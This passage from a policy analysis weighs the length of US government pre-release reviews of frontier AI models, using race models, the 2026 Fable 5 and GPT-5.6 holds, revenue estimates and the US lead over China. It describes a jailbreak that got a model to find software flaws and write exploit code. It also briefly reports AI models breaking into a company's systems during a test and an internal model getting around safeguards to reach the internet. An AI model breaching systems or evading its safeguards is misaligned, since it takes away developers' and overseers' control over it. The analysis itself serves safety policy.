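This restraint depends on each firm seeing what its rival is doing. If firms see only each other's released models, and these appear *L* days after the work is done, a firm can secretly race for *L* days before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. With *g* = 0.5, a 30-day lag can give a lead of 15 days of full-speed progress, and a 90-day lag can give 45. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint holds only while the lag is below some limit. A review that postpones release makes the lag longer, so it could undermine the caution it is meant to support. A review could instead strengthen that caution if evaluators report on progress inside the company. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having independent evaluators work within companies, and give METR as an example.

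This conflicts with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous. The teams in their model choose once and cannot react, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival's move, which makes cheating less attractive. Frontier developers release models every few weeks and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the real market.

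In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point. If they find out slowly or distrust each other, they may race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, however, finding out somewhat faster can make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for the other to stop first.

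The two games by Fudenberg and Koh also differ in where the danger comes from. In *Racing to Ruin* it comes from developing the technology, so delaying only the release would not reduce it. In the hidden-progress version of the later game, it comes from models in public use, so a delay would postpone it. Misuse by customers is a danger of this second kind. A model that escapes control inside the company fits *Racing to Ruin*, and governments could respond to that danger by starting review before internal deployment.

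### Whether developers would test less or more

Racing gives developers an incentive to cut their own tests, but a review that is certain to happen can remove that incentive. Suppose the developer that needs 21 days for its own work could cut this to 10 by skipping tests. With no review, it would launch 11 days earlier. With a 30-day review window running in parallel, it would gain nothing, because it would have to wait until day 30 either way. With a 14-day parallel window, it would launch 7 days earlier.

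The effect disappears if the review starts only after the developer has finished its own tests, because each day cut from those tests then brings the launch forward by a day, just as it would without a review. This is a drawback of the White House's reported preference for seeing models as close to release as possible. The effect is also weaker if rivals can decline the review, or if officials often finish well before the time limit.

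A developer might instead leave the testing to the government, depending on what happens after a bad result. It has good reason to look for a serious flaw earlier if finding one means a 10-day repair at the end of the review, but less reason if the evaluators can only offer advice.

### Gaming the clock

A fixed window also gives developers an incentive to start the review before the model is finished. If a developer submits an unfinished checkpoint 30 days before the final one is ready, a 30-day window will have closed by the time training ends, and the review adds no delay. But the evaluators will have tested a different and possibly weaker model, as with the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

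Under the formula for a single developer, with *r* = 0.1, testers find 95% of a model's flaws in 30 days. If 40% of the final model's flaws appear only in later training, testers would find only 57% of its flaws in 30 days with the unfinished checkpoint. They would find 63% in ten days with the final model.

Restarting the clock whenever a model changes in an important way would discourage developers from fixing flaws. A developer that finds a flaw on day 25 of a 30-day review could fix it and wait another 30 days, or keep quiet and launch on day 30. A rule that restarts the clock for new capabilities but not for safety fixes would avoid this, but someone would have to tell the two apart, and retraining often changes both.

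Developers could also stall. If a review ends after 30 days whatever the evaluators have found, a company gains by answering questions slowly or by providing access that keeps breaking down. Officials may also take the full 30 days to review a model that needed 10 if they face no consequences for doing so.

### The missing measurements

Race models predict the direction of an effect better than its size. They give good reasons to prefer shared delays to one-sided ones and to let rivals or regulators see progress inside companies. They cannot be used to choose between 14, 30 and 90 days, because nobody has measured most of their inputs. Han and colleagues turned to theory because data on the race were hard to get.

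The best review length can vary widely with the speed of testing alone. In the $100 billion example, it is 10 days if testers have a 50% chance of finding the flaw each day and 92 days if they have a 1% chance. That range covers nearly all the review lengths under debate in Washington. A count of how many flaws testers find on each day of review would narrow the range, but that count is missing. The lead between competitors and the daily cost of delay can also be measured, at least roughly.

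The probability and size of a catastrophe are much harder to estimate, since the worst cases have not happened, but the estimates need not be exact. At *r* = 0.1, doubling the probability, doubling the harm or halving the daily cost each adds only 7 days to the best review length, provided that some review was already worthwhile. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI can easily differ by a factor of a thousand, which would change the best length by 69 days.

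## What happened when the US government held releases back

These calculations can be compared with two real delays from the summer of 2026. In June the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models three days after their launch, and later that month it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Both holds lasted less than three weeks. They came after the executive order was signed on 2 June but before the framework was completed in August, so officials and companies were working out the procedure as they went.

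### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. As with the later 5.1 versions, the two were one model with different filters, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners got Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the models' safeguards in the weeks before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak.

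At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that cited national security without giving details. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same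 exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It also reported that CAISI had tested the safeguards before and after the repair and found them extraordinarily strong both times. If that is right, the original alarm is harder to understand.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, recounts that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, a sharply critical account from the first week, writes that officials telephoned Amodei about the jailbreak and were annoyed when he explained why he saw no need to shut the model down. Mowshowitz says Anthropic got 90 minutes' notice, and he regards the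 episode as a show of power. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests the administration wasn't only trying to punish Anthropic, though its treatment of the company may still have had a political motive.

The government seems to have softened its conditions during the talks. Officials first told WIRED that Anthropic would have to make sure nobody could bypass Fable's guardrails, a standard that security experts called impossible. In the end, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one.

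Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators expanded early access to its most advanced future models and their safeguards, along with staff to work alongside them and significant computing power for tests. It promised to warn officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could find it. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's technique would have scored close to the bottom on the first criterion.

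Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June, 14 days after the shutdown, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared it for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that his letter to Anthropic cited "significant progress" in the negotiations. The remaining Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, waited longer. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Bove's headline gives the length of Fable's outage as two weeks, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* gives it as roughly three.

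The settlement does not fit the directive very well. The directive restricted who could use the models, but the known fix, a classifier for one narrow technique, changed what the model would answer. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out, and Fable went back on sale worldwide. The classifier is unlikely to have needed the whole 19 days. Much of that time probably went on negotiation, so the length of the shutdown is weak evidence of how long it takes to test or fix a model.

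### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had more warning. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. It knew it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected to need government approval for each customer.

The White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to start with a small set of approved partners while the administration built its testing framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

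OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 companies on 26 June. Accounts differ on how tightly officials controlled the list. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). In its public post, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' names with the government. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and said that it supplied names and officials gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The distinction between feedback and approval may not have mattered much to OpenAI, whose main rival had just lost two models overnight.

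During the preview, CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. The Commerce Department then signed off on a wide release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", and he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*). This is the best testimony so far that a short government review improved a model, especially since Altman had wanted to release sooner. But he also had good reason to be polite, and it is hard to say how much the changes improved safety without knowing what they were.

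The government's request could have delayed the public release by anything from zero to 13 days. OpenAI planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers in any case. The request added little or no delay if OpenAI would have withheld the model from the public until the testers finished, but all 13 days if it would have launched to everyone on 26 June and kept testing. OpenAI's post supports both possibilities, since it attributes the limited preview to the government's request but elsewhere cites uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release.

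In the same post, OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It cooperated because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. The complaint about defenders has some force, since 20 companies are a tenth of the roughly 200 organisations that had Mythos Preview by June. OpenAI also considered GPT-5.6 less dangerous than the hold implied. It placed the model below its "Critical" level because, in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but never assembled a complete one by itself.

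### The later models

GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that extra safety testing had slowed the release. OpenAI itself decided to slow down. On 3 September it gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised paying customers access within days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluations by AISI and by Apollo Research, an independent testing group, but the length of any US review of Astra is unknown.

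The same uncertainty applies to most of the autumn's models. A senior administration official told Politico in September that reviewing models in the United States first had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, US officials reviewed Astra, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and the three models that the two companies launched on 22 September. The official did not say how many days any of the reviews took. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reports that OpenAI also pulled the release of GPT-6.1 at the end of September because of security worries. It is unclear whether the government was involved.

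| Model | US government review | Days counted | Did the release date move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Tests before launch, then withdrawal by order | 14 for the first US organisations (12 to 26 June), longer for other partners | Withdrawn 3 days after launch |
| Claude Fable 5 | Tests before launch, then withdrawal by order | 19 (12 June to 1 July) | Withdrawn 3 days after launch |
| GPT-5.6 | About a month of previews, then tests by CAISI | 13 (26 June to 9 July) | By 0 to 13 days |
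| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Yes, if the official's statement is accurate | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, if the official's statement is accurate | Unknown | Yes, by OpenAI's choice; days unknown |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes, if the official's statement is accurate | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes; days and government role unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
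| Claude Fable 5.2 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A review may still have taken place where the table says "Unknown", so the later rows can't show whether reviews became faster or slower once the framework existed. The three known lengths all come from a four-week period when the administration had announced a system but not yet built it, and the two Anthropic figures come from a single event.

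### Did American releases freeze in June?

One of the larger claims about the Fable shutdown is that it also stopped other companies' launches. On 21 June the forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote online that eight days without major AI news was "kinda weird". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, replied that he would assume the whole American industry was "effectively frozen from new public releases" until the government resolved the matter. *The Once and Future Fable 4* reproduces the exchange.

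Ball offered this as an assumption and didn't name any model that a company had postponed. He also had an interest in the subject, because OpenAI had just hired him as head of strategic futures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. Chance could also explain the eight quiet days, even if Chilson counted releases more strictly than Wildeford counted news. If releases came at random at the rate Chilson counted, one every 15 days, the chance of seeing none in eight days would be exp(−8/15), or about 59%, and the chance of seeing none in the 14 days between the shutdown and the GPT-5.6 preview would be about 39%.

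OpenAI does not seem to have been frozen either. It had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the shutdown, and it began the preview five days after Wildeford's post. Some companies may still have waited to see what happened to Anthropic, but evidence for that would have to come from their internal schedules.

Kevin Bryan added in the same exchange that companies had stopped releasing models, not developing them, and Ball agreed. This matters more than the dispute about the freeze. *The Once and Future Fable 4* argues that a developer whose best model might be restricted on release may keep it internal, "where the biggest risks are", and expects delays to weaken the business case for development only modestly. Long internal use is already common. OpenAI's staff, for example, had Astra for weeks before its launch, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra next generation work*.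 A government that holds back releases without looking at internal deployment could end up knowing less about the most capable models, much as Fudenberg and Koh's game of hidden progress predicts.

The holds had little visible effect on how the competitors ranked, partly by luck. Both leading companies were under restriction from 26 June to 1 July, so for those five days the two separate delays worked like a single delay applied to both. If GPT-5.6 had gone on general release on 26 June, OpenAI would have had those five days in the market without Fable. When GPT-5.6 did come out, some people who had tried both models still thought Fable was more capable. Competitors not subject to the two holds kept releasing models. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 appeared around the time of the shutdown, and Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models in the week of 9 July.

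### Putting Britain second

In June, American and British evaluators had worked on Fable's safeguards over the same weeks. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners saw the models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September.

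Anthropic had already limited the initial release of Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations. It said it was working with the government to widen access as quickly as possible.

Reviews take longer in sequence than in parallel if the developer waits for both. Suppose the US government uses its full 30 days and AISI needs 14. Both reviews would be finished by day 30 if they ran in parallel, but not until day 44 if they ran in sequence. A developer that launches on day 30 anyway loses no time, but AISI then gets no days before release. Mythos 5.1 was released this way, so the new order reduced pre-release testing instead of delaying the launch. Sequential reviews do no harm if the first reviewer is quick. If the US government took 10 days, AISI could finish on day 24 and nobody would have to wait.

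For Mythos 5.1, the loss was smaller than it looks, at least on cyberattacks, because AISI had suspended its highest-risk cyber evaluations at the time. But AISI could still have run its other tests, and after the Mythos 5 incident it was the obvious body to check whether the new version behaved the same way.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico revealed the request, the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and American developers could again share models with AISI before release (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). AISI later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is consistent with the reversal. A developer planning a launch in that period would have had to schedule British testing in the summer, drop it in September and restore it in October.

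### Two weeks, or no idea how long

Supporters of government review can point to GPT-5.6, which the developer changed after officials raised concerns and still released to the public within 13 days. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) summarizes their view that this was a responsible system at work, better than a reckless launch or a ban. Even the Anthropic dispute, which began with a surprise order on a Friday evening, ended well within the order's 30 days. On this view, the 14 days the industry requested was about right, and 90 would have been far too long.

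The two-week figure leaves out the time officials had already spent on the models. They first saw GPT-5.6 about a month before the preview, or roughly six weeks before general release, and they had worked on Fable's safeguards for weeks before its launch. In both cases, the two weeks produced repairs to a model that evaluators already understood. Reviewing a model new to everyone in 14 days would be much harder. The two cases are decent evidence that a prepared government can finish a review already under way in two weeks, but they offer little evidence that it can do the whole review in that time.

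Critics think officials' discretion over releases did more harm than the days of delay. Brad Smith of Microsoft has argued that the United States now regulates AI without clear or transparent rules, so each company has to negotiate for itself. Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve whichever 100 companies the government will allow. Bove saw a similar threat to Anthropic's planned share sale, since investors now had to consider that officials might switch off its models at will.

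Some of this follows from the overlap between the review and the developer's own launch work. The developer in the earlier example needs 21 days for that work, so a review that always takes 14 days and runs alongside it adds no delay. If four reviews in five instead take no time and the fifth takes 70 days, the average is still 14 days, but the long review delays its launch by 49 days, or about 10 days per model on average. Developers can absorb a wait by working through it only if they know about it in advance.

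A hold after launch is even worse, because no launch work is left to overlap with the review and every day of the hold is a day off the market. Fable was off the market for 19 days, about twice the 9 days that a planned 30-day window, run in parallel with launch work, would have added in the same example. The hold also took away a product that people had begun to build on. OpenAI, which had a month's notice and a rough end date, lost 13 days at most.

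Nobody has quantified the harm from the uncertainty, so the claim that it was greater than the harm from the delay itself is a judgement. The claim is persuasive for Anthropic, which lost its best product without warning and got it back on terms quite different from those officials first demanded. It is weaker for OpenAI, which launched at about the time Altman had told his staff to expect. Some surprise is also unavoidable, because a government should be able to act if a serious flaw comes to light three days after a launch, as it could under Anthropic's own proposal.

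A planned review might have prevented the Fable shutdown. If researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had been able to attack the finished safeguards for 30 days before general release, they could well have reported their technique early enough for Anthropic to train the new classifier before anyone outside depended on the model. But Anthropic expects people to keep finding narrow jailbreaks in every model on the market. If one of them is enough to take a model off sale, as it was on 12 June, a 90-day review hardly protects a developer from a shutdown any better than a 14-day review.

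## What a delay costs developers, users and countries

Anthropic could not sell Fable 5 for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July, but the loss is hard to see in its revenue. Its annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Revenue might have grown even faster without the shutdown, but a company does not lose all its income when it has to hold back its best model.

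### Release dates and leads

The leading developers replace their models quickly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general release on 9 July and launched GPT-6 Astra 56 days later. A 90-day delay is longer than either interval. If it had applied to Fable 5 alone, the model would have come out on 7 September, six days after Fable 5.1.

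A permanent review requirement would delay each model's successor too. If every model comes out 30 days late, each still spends as long on the market as before, and the whole series moves back by 30 days once. The delay hurts a developer more if a rival does not have to wait.

The leading developer's rivals are rarely far behind. Fable 5.1 and Astra came out two days apart, so even a 14-day delay can change which company launches first. Investors told Reuters they expect the lead to keep moving between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others with each new generation. The time a model stays the most capable is harder to measure than the gap between launches, because a model can lead in programming and trail in other work.

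### Whether customers switch

Astra won business quickly. Reuters reported on 19 September that, in the latest figures, Astra accounted for about 13% of the corporate AI spending tracked by Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. Customers of OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, also spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years.

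*从“减速”到“加油”！* (Pan, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, put OpenAI's share on OpenRouter at about 65% in early September and Anthropic's at about 35%, even though Anthropic had cut one of its Fable prices by 75%.

These figures show that some customers move within days, but they don't measure the cost of a delay. Fable 5.1 came out first and still lost ground, so customers were probably responding to how good the models were. With a 30-day delay, OpenAI might have won the same customers 30 days later, or it might have lost some of them for good, because Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 only 19 days after Astra.

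Most customers probably switch less easily than OpenRouter's users, who chose a service that makes switching simple. Large companies change suppliers slowly, and some investors told Reuters that for this reason they did not see Astra as a serious threat to Anthropic.

The June shutdown is a better test of what a delay costs. According to Pan, Anthropic accounted for more than half of the usage on OpenRouter from January to June, which includes 18 of the 19 days without Fable. Most of its customers there seem to have kept using its older models. GPT-5.6 was not yet on general release, so OpenAI could not take full advantage of Fable's absence. A company with a stronger rival might therefore have lost more.

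### Thirty days of revenue

Annualised revenue of $65 billion is about $178 million a day, or $5.3 billion in 30 days. That would be the cost of a 30-day delay if Anthropic had nothing else to sell. Since older models keep selling, a better estimate is

lost revenue = *R* × *n* × *x* × *T*,

where *R* is daily revenue, *n* is the share of revenue that the new model would bring in, *x* is the part of that money that customers would not spend on the company's older models instead, and *T* is the added delay in days.

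Neither *n* nor *x* is public. Suppose that Anthropic's models together account for 40% of the spending that Ramp tracks. Fable's 8% would then be a fifth of Anthropic's total, so *n* = 0.2. Suppose also that half the customers' money would go to older Claude models during the delay, so *x* = 0.5. The loss is then a tenth of total revenue:

| Added delay | Total revenue in that time | Estimated loss |
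|---|---|---|
| 9 days | $1.6 billion | $160 million |
| 14 days | $2.5 billion | $249 million |
| 30 days | $5.3 billion | $534 million |
| 90 days | $16.0 billion | $1.6 billion |

The 9-day row is the earlier example, in which a 30-day window runs alongside 21 days of launch work. The estimate is about $18 million a day, close to the $20 million assumed in the single-developer model, but the match is partly luck. The loss falls to under $4 million a day if customers would spend 90% of the money on older models, and rises to about $36 million if they would spend none of it there. In the single-developer model, with testers finding a tenth of the remaining flaws each day, this tenfold range changes the best length of a review by 23 days.

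Anthropic's growth provides a rough check. Its annualised revenue rose by about $8 billion a month in the first seven months of 2026. If a new model accounted for a whole month's growth and arrived 30 days late, annualised revenue would be $4 billion lower on average during the delay, and Anthropic would lose about $330 million in revenue. The loss would end there if the missing customers all signed up on day 30. If annualised revenue instead stayed $8 billion lower for another year, Anthropic would lose a further $8 billion.

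The second outcome is extreme, because one model is unlikely to account for all the growth. But the calculation suggests that the largest cost of a delay could come after it ends, from customers the developer never gains. There is no public count of these customers.

Lost revenue also differs from lost profit. OpenAI made an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. During a delay, a company can do research on the chips that would have served the model's customers, but it still has to pay for its data centres, so it saves only part of what it would have spent.

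### Delays that companies chose

Managers know their own sales figures, so the delays they choose are evidence of what they think a delay costs. Amodei said at an event held by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe it was. Anthropic was then a start-up without a product, but in 2026 both leading companies chose to slow down while selling billions of dollars' worth of AI each quarter.

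On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not begin pretraining its next models until January, at least six weeks later than planned. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. The company wanted time to protect the models' parameters from theft and to improve the models' alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. No incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic could extend the delay if progress by January was too slow.

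Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) described a separate pause in the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models, and it delayed some launches while it improved them. Amodei also mentioned a model that Anthropic had kept from full internal deployment while it strengthened its monitoring.

Several news reports confused Anthropic's training delay with its release pause. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that the company was pausing the release of its latest model for six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described the training delay correctly, but under a headline about release. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed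 limit*, distinguished the two. The six-week training delay applies to a model that did not yet exist. The release pause applies to finished models, so it is the closer parallel to a government review, but Anthropic did not say how long it would last.

| Company | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of the first Claude | About six months |
| OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models, August 2026 | Two weeks |
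| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of the same kind of training | Unknown; still on hold on 18 August |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next generation | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic | General release of some frontier models | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Use of new frontier models to improve later ones | 14 days |

Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China (quoted in full in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. A six-week review before release should set a developer back less, because it mainly delays sales, whereas pausing pretraining also delays research.

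He also had a reason to stress the size of the sacrifice, because he was asking Congress to impose similar limits on everyone. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot check this. If the delay was real, Anthropic's managers must have thought the extra security justified a delay of at least six weeks. They might still find an imposed six-week delay harder to accept, because a company that delays by choice can pick the moment when waiting would harm it least.

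The last row of the table suggests that a company will accept a wait several times as long if its rivals have to wait too. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. He called the shorter wait an experiment that might grow, so competition may not explain the whole difference.

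### What the share price shows

Investors do not seem to have expected the six-week delay to ruin Anthropic. The company's shares, which had started trading earlier in November, rose when Amodei announced the delay. Nolan put the rise at roughly 7% when the market opened. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters figure of about 8% in early trading, to $98.85.

It is hard to conclude much more from one morning of trading. The 8% rise to $98.85 started from about $91.50, and the shares had been below their $83 offer price the previous week, so they had already gained more than 10% before the announcement. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could have moved the price in either direction. Some investors may have welcomed the security work or feared a longer delay. The company also chose to delay training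 itself, and investors might have reacted differently to a government order that stopped it selling a finished model.

### OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's reported rush

OpenAI announced its own slowdown on 18 August. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for customers. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to a July incident, in which the company's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and to early signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

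Sam Altman said the pause would affect later releases and that OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon. Astra came out 16 days after the announcement. A training pause can therefore take months to affect a company's sales, and by then its effect is hard to separate from other causes. Liu also reports that some online commenters suspected the pause was a marketing exercise or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly.

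Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. According to Lotz, OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead, but he does not quantify either.

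Reporting from September seemed to show competition having the opposite effect. It is decent evidence that a rival's success influences when companies release models, but not that Anthropic cut its testing short. Pan wrote that Anthropic was considering bringing a new model forward because of Astra, only a week after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Pan relied on a Reuters story whose three sources said that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum before its share sale. They did not say that the launch would be earlier than planned, and one said that the company was still evaluating the model's safety. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 three days after the story appeared, so if that was the model in question, the launch was already close.

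### The American lead over China

Estimates of the American lead are given in either time or test scores, and only those in time can be compared with the length of a delay. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found that the best Chinese models were 6% behind on test scores in June, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, though the Chinese state owns that newspaper.

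To convert a gap in scores into time, you need to know how fast the scores are rising. A 6% gap is about six months if the leading score rises by 1% a month, but two months if it rises by 3%. Scores also bunch together at the top of an easy test, which can make a large difference in ability look small.

Estimates in months are more useful here. A Mozilla report put China's open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months because of export controls on chips, China's slow progress with its own chips, and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers).

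Individual models can seem much closer. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and claimed that it was comparable to Claude Fable, which had first come out 37 days earlier. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire called K3 probably the most capable Chinese model. He did not simply accept Moonshot's claim, however, and pointed to a joint assessment by the American and British governments.

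Suppose that a review delays American companies and not Chinese ones, and that each day of review costs a full day of the lead. The share of the lead it would use up is then:

| American lead | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12% | 25% | 74% |
| 6 months | 8% | 16% | 49% |
| 9 months | 5% | 11% | 33% |
| 12 months | 4% | 8% | 25% |

On these figures, the worry about China is a serious objection to a 90-day review, a modest one to 30 days and a weak one to 14. The figures probably overstate the loss, even for 90 days, if the review delays only the release, because research inside the companies continues. A rule that makes every model 30 days late also reduces the lead in released models by 30 days in total, not by another 30 with each new model. Chinese developers that learn from American models by distillation would also have to wait for those models.

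The loss is larger if the review keeps the developer's own researchers from using the model, as the reported limits on staff access might. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. Superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would arrive 37 days later if companies waited 14 days before using each new model in AI research, and 126 days later if they waited 60 days. Linear interpolation between these results gives a delay of about 68 days for a 30-day wait, or a quarter of a nine-month lead.

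The time lost is longer than the wait, presumably because the wait applies to one model after another. Researchers limit the loss by continuing to use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The forecast depends on many guesses about how AI speeds up research, so its ratio of roughly two days lost for each day of waiting is more useful than its dates. The ratio suggests that the rules on staff access could matter more to the national lead than whether the review lasts 14 or 30 days.

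People who accept similar estimates of the United States' lead still disagree about how to use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, the choice between 14 and 90 days makes little difference to the largest risks. Neither position is a reason to reject a 30-day review.

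A short lead also limits what a delay can achieve. If open-weight models are four months behind, anyone can download something similar about four months after an American model is ready. A 90-day review would take up three-quarters of the time in which holding the model back makes a difference.

### China's own filing rules

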